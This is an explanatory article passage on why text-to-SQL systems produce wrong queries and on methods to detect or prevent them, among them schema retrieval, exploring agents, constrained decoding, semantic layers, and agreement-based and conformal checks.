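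*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't help with difficult cases. The voided sales are arguably a difficult case, because a good reply could ask, state an assumption or show both results.

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Like OpenAI's new version, it relies heavily on the model's judgement, so neither gives a fixed rule for when to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the document describes and promises to report where it doesn't, for example in system cards, as it did with Claude Mythos 5's results on missing references.

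## How much does access to the real schema fix?

Access to the real schema removes most invented names but does much less to prevent queries that misuse real names, as the test by Mishra and colleagues showed. Stronger models show the same pattern. In an April 2026 benchmark, three leading models given the full schema answered only about half of the questions correctly. Adding a short document that explained what the data meant raised this to about two-thirds.

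### Why not paste in the whole schema?

Pasting the schema into the prompt works well for a small database. The databases in Spider average about five tables and 28 columns, which fit easily. Company databases can be far larger. Dave and colleagues report that the databases in Spider 2.0, a harder successor based on real company work, often have more than a thousand columns. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) cites another benchmark with 971 tables across 18 databases.

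A schema of that size may be more text than a model can take in at once. Even if it fits, the few relevant columns sit among hundreds of irrelevant ones. *Database Context Compression for Text-to-SQL on Real-World Large Databases* (2026) reports that the names are often opaque and that the documentation for one database can run to tens of pages. A pasted copy also goes out of date. If the company renames posted_dt, a model working from last month's copy will write a query that fails, even though it copied the name correctly.

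The usual solution is *schema retrieval*, searching for the relevant part of the schema and giving the model only that part. *APEX-SQL* (2026) describes the aim as finding the smallest part that is still sufficient. Leaving out a needed column is worse than including an unneeded one, because without the needed column no correct query is possible and the model may guess.

Good retrieval systems still leave out some needed fields. On schemas with more than 500 fields, the system in *EviLink* (2026) kept every needed field for 148 of 168 questions (88%), using an average of about 295,000 tokens per question. The best competing system did so for 124. On small schemas, the *EviLink* system kept every needed field for 98% of questions.

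Even perfect retrieval would leave many errors. *NIFT-SQL* reports results on BEAVER, a benchmark drawn from companies' own data warehouses. Telling one system exactly which tables, columns and links to use raised its average accuracy over seven models from 9.5% to 18.9%. With correct hints for every part of the task, the best systems using GPT-5.2 reached 30.1%. Current models would probably do better, but most of these failures had causes other than failing to find the right columns.

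### CRUSH4SQL: inventing a schema to search with

Searching a schema is difficult because users' words often don't match the column names. Kothyari, Dhingra and colleagues (2023), in *CRUSH4SQL*, found a use for invented schemas here. Their example is a question about how female school enrolment and GDP changed in Cameroon between 2010 and 2020. No column is likely to be called "Cameroon" or "2010", so the search has to look for a country column and a year column instead. The system works in four steps:

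1. A language model, GPT-3, invents a small schema that could answer the question. It might produce a table called Indicators, with columns for name, country and year, and another called Education enrollment data, with columns for type, country, year and value.
2. The system turns each invented column, together with the question, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents meaning. It then finds the real columns with the most similar embeddings. The two invented tables should lead it to the real tables Development indicators and Education statistics.
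3. It chooses a limited number of these real columns, favouring a set that covers every invented column and comes from the same or linked tables.
4. It gives the chosen columns to the model that writes the SQL.

A search of the database's own columns can use an invented name to find the right column, as long as the name resembles that column more than it resembles the others. In a query, the name would have to be exactly right. A poor guess can make the search miss a column, but everything it returns will be a real column.

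Some invented columns are poor search keys because they match almost everything. The system therefore scores the match between an invented column k and a real column d as

```text
s(k, d)  =  ½ × (1 + cos(k, d)) × σ(H_avg − H(k))
```

Here cos(k, d) is the similarity of the two embeddings. H(k) is the entropy of k's matches, which is high when k resembles many real columns about equally, and H_avg is the average entropy. The function σ turns the difference between the two entropies into a weight between 0 and 1, so a vague name such as "id" gets less weight than a distinctive one.

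The researchers also asked for the ids of students who both have friends and are liked. The right columns were student_id in a table of friends and liked_id in a table of likes. An ordinary search using only the question found neither. It returned ten columns, mostly student and school identifiers from unrelated tables. CRUSH4SQL also returned ten columns, and both of the right ones were among them.

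Kothyari and colleagues tested the method on three large schemas. They made two by combining the databases in Spider and BIRD, and took the third from a national warehouse of social statistics. The table shows the share of needed columns that each method found, or needed tables in the case of the warehouse:

| Schema | Limit of 10: best other method | Limit of 10: CRUSH4SQL | Limit of 100: best other method | Limit of 100: CRUSH4SQL |
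|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, 4,502 columns | 77% | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| BIRD, 798 columns | 56% | 71% | 93% | 97% |
| Social statistics, about 18,000 columns | 49% | 58% | 76% | 75% |

The advantage mostly disappears when the system can return 100 columns. But giving more columns to the model that writes the SQL doesn't always help. On the combined Spider schema, execution accuracy was 64% with 20 or 30 columns from CRUSH4SQL and 62% with 100. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, although the researchers suggest that irrelevant columns distracted the model.

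The invented schema itself seems to help the search. When the researchers asked GPT-3 only to list the question's key variables, the search found 73% of the needed Spider columns within ten results, compared with 83% when GPT-3 invented a schema. But the method probably depends on descriptive column names. An invented order_date might lead to posted_dt, but it's unlikely to lead to a column named c_06e4c unless the database also stores a written description of that column.

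### TRUST-SQL: exploring before answering

An agent with a live connection can look up the schema for itself. *TRUST-SQL*, from March 2026, describes an agent that starts with no schema and has four kinds of action:

1. *Explore*: query the database for its tables, columns and links.
2. *Propose*: write down the tables and columns it will use, including only those it has verified.
3. *Generate*: write a query from that list and run it.
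4. *Confirm*: submit the final query.

The agent can go back to an earlier step if something is missing. In one example, it was asked for the phone numbers of directly funded charter schools that opened after 1 January 2000. It listed the tables, read their definitions, and then checked the values in the Charter Funding Type column, where it found "Directly funded". It used that value in its query, which was correct. When it was given the full schema at the start, the agent skipped this exploration and returned all charter schools, whatever their funding. The schema included the column's name but not its values, which is the same problem as the unknown codes in void_flag.

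The researchers chose the four steps after a pilot study with Qwen3-8B on BIRD:

| Steps available to the agent | Share of failures caused by invented names |
|---|---|
| Explore, confirm | 26.4% |
| Explore, generate, confirm | 14.2% |
| Explore, propose, generate, confirm | 2.8% |

Running the query before submitting it removed some invented names, and committing to a list of verified names removed most of the rest. But the number of queries with the right tables and columns and the wrong logic rose from 268 to 330. Each failure has only one label, so a query that would have failed on an invented name can now be counted as a logic failure instead. The increase therefore doesn't mean that committing to a list made the agent's reasoning worse.

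The proposal step also had a much smaller effect on accuracy than on invented names. In a separate test, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on example explorations with and without the step. Accuracy was 46.2% with it and 45.1% without it, a difference of about 17 questions out of 1,534.

### Separate credit for exploring and writing

The researchers then trained the agents further with reinforcement learning. In the standard version of their method, the model attempts each question several times. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit for the final result, so the training signal doesn't indicate whether a failed attempt went wrong in the exploration or in the query.

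*TRUST-SQL* gives each attempt two scores. The overall score is 1 for a correct result, 0.2 for a query that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 for one that fails, plus 0.1 if the agent followed the procedure without errors. The exploration score is 1 if the proposal contains exactly the tables and columns in the reference query and the final result is also correct. Otherwise it is 0. The training turns each score into credit by comparing it with the other attempts at the same question:

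```text
credit  =  (score − group average) / group standard deviation
```

The overall credit applies to the whole attempt. The exploration credit applies only to the text up to the last proposal, and has a quarter of the weight. For example, four attempts at one question might get these credits:

| Attempt | Proposed columns | Final query | Exploration credit | Overall credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
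| A | Exactly right | Correct | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| B | One unnecessary column | Correct | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| C | Exactly right | Runs, wrong result | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| D | Wrong | Fails | −0.6 | −1.3 |

Attempt C found the right columns but got no more exploration credit than D. Under the default rule, the exploration signal therefore depends on errors in the query, although the researchers describe it as independent of them. The rule favours A over B, so the agent learns to propose only what it needs. When the researchers rewarded exact proposals regardless of the final result, the agent explored more than necessary and accuracy was 52.7%, compared with 64.5% under the default rule.

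Separate credit improved accuracy on BIRD. Accuracy was 60.9% when training used only the overall score, 58.7% when it added the exploration score to the same total, and 64.5% when it kept the two apart. The researchers report a 9.9% relative improvement over the standard method, but that figure compares 64.5% with 58.7%. The standard method achieved 60.9%, so the relative improvement over it is 5.9%.

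### Exploring compared with having the full schema

The trained agents started with no schema, while the rival systems received all of it. These are the execution accuracies for single attempts:

| Model size (parameters) | BIRD: TRUST-SQL | BIRD: best rival | Spider: TRUST-SQL | Spider: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 billion | 64.9% | 63.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| 7–8 billion | 65.8% | 63.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
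| 14 billion | 68.1% | 67.2% | 83.9% | 88.3% |

The rivals also had different training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the schema. A fairer comparison gives the same model the schema in one run and withholds it in another:

| Model, tested on BIRD | Explores for itself | Receives the full schema |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3% | 46.3% |
| TRUST-SQL, 4 billion parameters | 64.9% | 64.8% |
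| GLM-5.1 | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 69.3% |

After training, the small agent gained nothing from having the full schema. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no special training, scored only two percentage points lower without the schema. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stopped after one or two steps, and GLM-5.1 made many lookups that didn't help.

The trained agents rarely invented names. Among 144 failures of the 8-billion-parameter version, 3 involved an invented name, 44 a wrong choice of tables or columns, and 96 an error of meaning. But these are only about a quarter of its failures on BIRD, which would number about 525 at an accuracy of 65.8%.

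These tests also don't show that exploration solves the problem of large schemas. The BIRD databases in the test average about 73 columns each, few enough to paste into a prompt. On 135 questions from the much harder Spider 2.0, the same agent scored 14.8%, and GPT-4o with the full schema scored 15.6%. Exploration also needs a connection to the database, and people who paste a question into a chat usually haven't provided one.

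### Allowing only names that exist

A system that has the schema can also prevent the model from writing an invented name. Each time the model chooses its next token, *constrained generation* sets the probability to zero for any token that would break the rules of SQL or begin a name that isn't in the schema. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

*T5QL* (2022) gives an example in which the model joined two tables on song_id, a column that didn't exist. With its output constrained, the model correctly wrote singer_id. *IterGen* (2024) does something similar. It lets the model finish a name, checks the name against the schema, and goes back to try again if the name isn't there.

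But the best remaining name isn't always the right one. Suppose sales_hdr also has a column called created_dt, which records when someone typed in the sale. The model might give these probabilities for the date column in the 90-day query, treating each name as a single token:

| Column | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| order_date (does not exist) | 80% | 0% |
| created_dt | 12% | 60% |
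| posted_dt | 8% | 40% |

Without the constraint, the model would most likely write order_date, and the database would return an error. With it, the model would most likely write created_dt, and the query would run without an error but could leave the wrong customers on the list.

A model restricted to the real schema can still write a query for a question the database can't answer. If a user asks for customers who haven't visited in 90 days and there is no visits table, the model can't invent one, but it can count sales instead. A constrained system needs some way to stop and report that the schema doesn't contain the data needed.

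A model limited to real table and column names can still answer incorrectly. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick (2026) tested four small Qwen2.5 models on Spider in *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling*. Under this limit, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, got only 60.0% of questions right when it took the most likely token at each step.

Without the constraint, the same model scored 64.3%. The constraint corrected 28 answers and spoiled 73, because the researchers' grammar left out some ordinary parts of SQL, such as the condition IS NOT NULL. When the model started to write one of these, the constraint forced it to continue in some other way. The fault is in the grammar, not in the general method. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) used the same Spider questions with a corrected grammar from another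 project, and the constraint improved every model tested.

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) uses the technique to protect private data. The system might let a query calculate the average salary but not list individual salaries. It never broke these rules in tests, and it refused if no permitted column was left. But on questions that a permitted query could answer, a 32-billion-parameter model returned the right result for only 48.2% of those based on Spider and 18.2% of those based on BIRD. The model can still choose the wrong permitted column, much as Hoang's travel assistant could show real flights that didn't match the request.

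The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so Miyamoto and colleagues could apply it to three open models but not to the two Claude models they used for comparison.

### What a semantic layer adds

A *semantic layer* is an authoritative description of what the data in a database means. It might specify which table to use for online sales, how the company calculates its profit margin, or what the codes in a column stand for. For the 90-day query, one line would be enough: "Sales with void_flag = 'Y' are cancelled and do not count as orders." This line supplies the rule and the stored value, which the schema lacks.

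A semantic layer can be a document in the model's prompt, or software that turns requests for defined measures into SQL. The software can return an error if a request uses an undefined measure, whereas a model can ignore the document.

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested the document version in April 2026. They wrote 100 questions, at five levels of difficulty, about a public database of 25 tables for a fictional retailer. Each model answered every question twice, once with the full schema and once with the schema plus a document of about 9,000 characters. The models had one attempt at each query and couldn't explore the database. Rumiantsau and Fokeev dropped one question because its reference query needed too much memory. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the results matched the reference answers.

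| Model | Schema only | Schema and document | Right only with the document | Right only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 questions | 5 questions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 questions | 8 questions |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 questions | 4 questions |

In this test, the document mattered more than the choice of model. The improvements it brought are too large to be chance, but chance could explain the differences between the models.

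Most of the errors the document prevented would have been silent. For example, one table records each product's daily stock. Without the document, models often added up all the days, which made the stock figure about a thousand times too large. Models also interpreted "last quarter" relative to today's date and found nothing, because the data ends in 2009. In both cases, the table and column names were real and the query ran.

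The document didn't help much with questions that needed percentiles, correlations or very complex queries. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong.

The improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, which sells semantic-layer software. They deliberately included questions that depend on the database's unusual conventions, which the document explains. The document's author knew the data but hadn't seen the final wording of the questions. The benefit would probably be smaller on a database with few unwritten rules, or with a document that misses the important ones. But it could be larger. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a study of drug-safety questions in which a similar document raised GPT-4's accuracy from 8.3% to 78.3%.

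### The same data under different schemas

How a company organises its tables also affects the answers. If it moved cancelled sales into a separate table, the second 90-day query would be correct without any condition on void_flag. The user's question and the facts would be the same, but a correct query would no longer depend on an unwritten rule.

Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, tested this in May 2026. They stored the same data about a social media service under ten different schemas, and did the same for a shop. One schema might keep all types of account in a single table with a column for the type, while another has a separate table for each type. Four models wrote queries for 15 questions about each business, and the researchers checked how often two schemas gave the same result:

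| Model family | Agreement: social media | Agreement: shop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The shop results are higher partly because its questions were clearer and the researchers used some newer models.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because the researchers had no reference answers, but they do imply an upper limit on accuracy. If a question has one right answer and two schemas give different results, at most one result can be right. With an agreement rate of a, average accuracy can be at most (1 + a)/2, which is about 72% for the GPT model on the social media questions. The true figure could be much lower, because two schemas can also give the same wrong answer.

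Some of the disagreements came from missing conditions. When one schema stored live streams in the same table as other live content, Claude didn't filter by type and returned about 2,000 extra rows. On another question, a model counted only creators who were also streamers, returning 1,480 rows instead of 2,843. Other disagreements were less clearly errors. Asked how many clips came from each live stream, Claude included streams with no clips under one schema and left them out under another. Either reading is reasonable, but a user wouldn't know that the choice depended on how the tables were laid out.

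The models were generally more consistent when each type of thing had its own table and the links between tables were explicit. For the shop, the researchers also added a description of the things in the database, how they relate, and how the schema represents them. The models then disagreed only about 10% of the time. Companies rarely have such a description, and some errors remained even with it. In the answers to a question about which clothes the shop pairs with the most accessories, the same item had five accessories under one schema and four under another.

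## How can wrong queries that run without error be detected?

The main methods involve rewording the question, asking for several queries or having another model review the result, and treating disagreement as a sign of error. They catch some wrong queries but miss many. In an October 2026 test, 40 of GPT-5.1's 73 wrong answers passed a check that required at least four of five attempts to return the same result. The hardest errors to detect are those a model makes every time, which could include counting voided sales as orders.

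### What a successful run leaves open

The second 90-day query would pass a name check such as the Hallucination Index and run without an error. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) give a similar example, based on a pattern they have met in practice. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows with that state in the location column and returns 2, but the right answer is 213. The organisation stopped filling in that column years ago, and the state now appears only at the start of each site's identifier.

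Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, measured how well a successful run predicts that a query is right. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, and Richardson evaluated the most common one, which was right for 45% of the questions. The table shows how well different signals separated right queries from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, the chance that a signal scores a randomly chosen right query higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

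| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Many samples return the same result | 0.613 |
| Many samples have the same text | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o judges the query | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the query | 0.776 |
| Both judges combined | 0.822 |

Knowing that a query ran and returned rows did not help detect wrong queries. An empty result can be a warning, but its usefulness varies. Mishra and colleagues point out that it may mean a condition is too strict or may be the right answer. In Venkat and Anjali's tests, answers based on an empty result were right 3% to 7% of the time on BIRD and 73% on Spider.

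### Schema errors and logic errors

Many text-to-SQL systems first choose the relevant tables and columns, a step called *schema linking*, and then write the query. Qu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Before Generation, Align it!*, divide errors in the same way. Schema-based errors misread the database's structure or values, while logic-based errors combine or calculate the data wrongly. They describe three types of each:

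| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schema: contradicts the structure | 30% | Looks for a translation's language in the wrong table |
| Schema: unneeded columns | 49% | Returns the tallest player's height as well as the name |
| Schema: wrong form of a value | 24% | Searches for "blue" when the database stores "Blue" |
| Logic: unneeded tables | 15% | Joins a third table to find a chemical bond's type |
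| Logic: misused clauses | 25% | Groups posts when it only needs to sort them |
| Logic: faulty calculation | 17% | Calls a DIVIDE function that does not exist |

The shares add up to 160%, presumably because one query can have several errors. The error categories also don't separate visible errors from silent ones. The missing DIVIDE function is a logic error that stops the query, while the search for "blue" has a schema error but still runs and finds nothing.

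Logic seems to be the larger problem once a model has the schema. In Richardson's test, accuracy hardly changed with the number of tables a query had to join. Accuracy was 28% for questions that needed arithmetic, such as a ratio or percentage, and 49% for the rest.

### SQLHD: changing the question

Software testers often have to check a program without knowing the right output. One solution is *metamorphic testing*, which changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same answer for x and π − x, whatever that answer is. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing*, apply this idea to database questions. Their method, SQLHD, has two stages:

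1. A model lists the tables and columns that the question needs. SQLHD changes the question or the schema, asks for the list again and checks whether the two lists have the expected relation. There are eight kinds of change.
2. If the first stage finds no problem, the model uses its list to write a query. SQLHD makes another kind of change, from a second set of nine, gets a new query, runs both and compares the results.

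One change in the first stage replaces a comparison with its opposite. "Which accounts spent more than $500?" becomes "Which accounts spent less than $500?" Both questions need the same columns, so if the model lists a sales amount for one and a credit limit for the other, at least one list must be wrong.

One change in the second stage adds an opening such as "Show me" to the question, which should leave the result the same. In a published example, the question asks for the major and age of every student who doesn't own a cat. The model's query returned 35 rows when the question began with "Show me" but failed or returned nothing when it didn't, so SQLHD flagged the pair.

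The query that returned 35 rows is also wrong. It uses a LEFT JOIN, which keeps every student, and has no later condition to remove the cat owners. If the model had made this mistake both times, the results would have matched and SQLHD would not have detected it. Similarly, a model that always counts voided sales will do so whether or not the question includes "Show me".

SQLHD can also flag correct answers. One change removes a condition from the question, but the published procedure still expects the same columns. For example, a question about customers in Ohio no longer needs a state column once "in Ohio" is removed.

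Yang and colleagues tested SQLHD on four sets of reworded questions from Spider and BIRD, using four models and a version of GLM-4 that ran inside Qu and colleagues' text-to-SQL system. They report F1 scores from 69.4% to 82.8%. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real errors, with *recall*, the share of real errors that the method flags:

```text
F1  =  2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
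```

For GLM-4 on one of the Spider sets, SQLHD had a precision of 62.5% and a recall of 94.6%, for an F1 of 75.3%. On this reading, it missed few errors, but more than a third of its flags were false alarms.

However, these scores are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues' formal definitions treat a query *without* a hallucination as the positive case, but their discussion treats recall as the share of hallucinations caught. Under the formal definitions, high recall would mean only that SQLHD rarely flags a good query, and the reported precision would mean that more than a third of the queries it passed were bad. They also say that SQLHD outperforms asking a model to evaluate its own answer, but they publish no scores for that baseline. The method needs about twelve model calls per question, or about half that if it stops once the first few checks find no problem.

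### Errors that persist and errors that appear late

SQLHD assumes that a mistake in choosing columns can carry over into the final query. Moore and colleagues examined how often mistakes carry over in this way. They broke 500 BIRD queries into 1,384 steps, each a simpler query that could run on its own, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for each step. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic then answered the questions.

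An error of one of Qu and colleagues' six types is *recurrent* if the same type appears in both an earlier step and the final query, and *emergent* if it appears only in the final query. For most types, a model was more likely to make the error in the final query if it had already made it in an earlier step. References to tables or columns that don't exist were common and tended to recur. Misused clauses, such as an unnecessary GROUP BY, were comparatively likely to be emergent. Qu and colleagues describe these differences in the text without giving percentages.

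Many final errors can be new even when the recurrence rate is high and the emergence rate is low. Suppose an error appears early in 100 of 500 cases and recurs at the end in 60 of them, while 40 of the other 400 cases develop it at the end. The recurrence rate is 60% and the emergence rate is 10%, but 40 of the 100 final errors are new.

When models could see their earlier questions and answers, they generally repeated errors more often and made new ones less often. Average accuracy barely changed, at 37.6% with the history and 38.3% without it. A user who builds up a query over several messages may therefore want to check the first version carefully, though the study doesn't show that early errors cause later ones.

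The category for unneeded columns is only a proxy for error, since an extra column, such as the tallest player's height, may do no harm. The program that labels errors also needs a reference query for every step, so it can help researchers study errors but can't check the query for a user's new question.

### Agreement among sampled queries

A system can also ask the same model the same question several times, run the queries and count how many return the same result. The usual reason for trusting the most common result, given in *ReToolSQL* (2026), is that wrong queries tend to produce many different results while right ones return the same one.

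Venkat and Anjali tested this with five GPT-5.1 answers per question. The first answer is the one the user would see, and the others serve only as a comparison. They had set the cut-offs in advance:

| Attempts with the shown result | What the system does | Spider: right | Spider: wrong | BIRD: right | BIRD: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Shows the answer | 849 | 40 | 970 | 107 |
| 3 | Shows it with a warning | 27 | 7 | 95 | 35 |
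| 2 or fewer | Withholds it | 34 | 26 | 110 | 107 |

On BIRD, 90% of the answers shown without a warning were right, compared with 82.5% of all answers. But 43% of the wrong answers on BIRD and 55% of those on Spider were shown without a warning.

Extra checks for problems such as missing tables, bad joins and unsupported figures helped little on Spider. They flagged 9 more wrong answers, but they also removed 157 right answers from the top row. Yet when the researchers planted missing tables and similar faults, the relevant checks caught every one. Tests on planted errors can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector catches a model's own mistakes.

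Five answers cost about five times as much as one. The results also depend on GPT-5.4, which graded the answers. Two versions of the grading put accuracy on the same BIRD answers at 73% and 83%. Venkat and Anjali founded the company that makes the system they tested, although many of their findings are unfavourable to its original design.

### Why samples agree on the same default

Repeated sampling shows how strongly a model prefers one answer, but it doesn't supply a fact that was missing from the prompt. Suppose a model wrongly counts voided sales as orders in 95% of its attempts. About 98% of the time, at least four of five attempts will make this mistake, and the system will show the wrong list without a warning. Fifty samples would measure the model's preference more precisely but wouldn't reveal the company's rule on voided sales.

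Richardson found that agreement was a weaker signal on simpler queries, where GPT-4o-mini often gave the same wrong answer every time. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.638 on these queries and 0.690 on queries with more complex logic. GPT-4o as a judge scored 0.755 on the simpler queries, because a judge can compare the calculation with the question instead of counting votes.

A judge needs to be a capable model. In *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), six older models scored only 6% to 19% at detecting queries that used the wrong table. Asking the model that wrote a query to review it may not help much. When GPT-4o-mini revised its queries in Richardson's test, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, but the model gave 99% of the revised queries a confidence of at least 90%.

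Comparing a model's results with a second model's can expose some errors specific to the first. Venkat and Anjali had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the Spider questions too. When its result differed from GPT-5.1's, GPT-5.1 was right 81% of the time, compared with 92.6% overall. But models can share a default interpretation, as they did in ABISS, and neither model has access to a rule that nobody has written down.

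### Limiting the error rate

*Conformal abstention* turns a confidence score into a limit on errors. The system first answers a set of calibration questions whose right answers are known. It then chooses a confidence threshold and declines any new question that scores below it. With n calibration questions, of which the system answers w wrongly at that threshold, the rule is

```text
(w + 1) / (n + 1)  ≤  α
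```

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 254 calibration questions and a limit of 10%, the system can answer at most 24 of them wrongly. The guarantee is an average over new questions drawn in the same way as the calibration questions, so it may not hold for a different department or database. It also counts abstentions as harmless. If the system answers only half of all questions and 10% of all questions get a wrong answer, then 20% of the answers it gives are wrong.

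Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, found a more basic problem with how developers check calibration answers. They usually run the answer and the reference query on one database and compare the results. If that database has no voided sales, a query that ignores void_flag will return the same result as one that handles it correctly. *ESQ-Bench* (2026) classifies such cases as *silent divergence*.

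Liu and colleagues tested four models on 508 Spider questions, with 50 samples per question and a 10% limit. Checking the answers on many databases instead of one raised the measured error rate by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points. Two SQL experts then judged the answers from two of the models and put the real error rates at 20.0% and 17.2%.

Using more databases did not fully solve the problem. The experts judged that only about 37% of the answers the stricter test rejected were wrong, and they found errors in 15% to 18% of those it accepted. Some of the reference queries were faulty, so a mathematical guarantee depends on whether the answers someone has marked as correct really are correct.

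Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, apply a similar method to schema linking. Their system monitors the model's internal activity as the model lists tables, and stops when it detects that the model is about to make a mistake. On BIRD, the system completed the list for 68% of questions, and 98.9% of those lists were exactly right. Without abstention, the model's list was right for 79.7% of all questions. The system stopped unnecessarily on about 13% of questions.

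The guarantee doesn't cover the logic of the final query. In another test, a person helped whenever the system stopped, which raised accuracy to about 97% for tables and 96% for columns. Even so, only about 65% of the final queries were right.

### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Name check | The schema | Misused real names and faulty logic |
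| Successful run | A database connection | All silent errors |
| SQLHD | The database and about 12 model calls | Mistakes that survive rewording |
| Error tracing, as in Moore and colleagues | A reference query for each step | Most omitted conditions |
| Agreement among samples | The database and several full answers | Mistakes the model makes consistently |
| Another model as judge | The schema and at least one extra call | Rules absent from the prompt, and some logic errors |
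| Conformal abstention | A confidence score and marked calibration answers | Confident mistakes, and errors in the marking |

Combining methods can help because they detect different faults. *SQLens* (2025) combines database signals, which are better at finding structural and value errors, with language-model signals, which are better at finding faulty logic. But none of the methods in the table would reliably catch the voided sales unless someone had written down how the company treats them.

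Venkat and Anjali propose turning such rules into checks. If the company records that voided sales don't count as orders, a program could flag any query about orders that ignores void_flag, even if every sample agrees. They have not yet tested how many errors this would catch or how many correct answers it would block.
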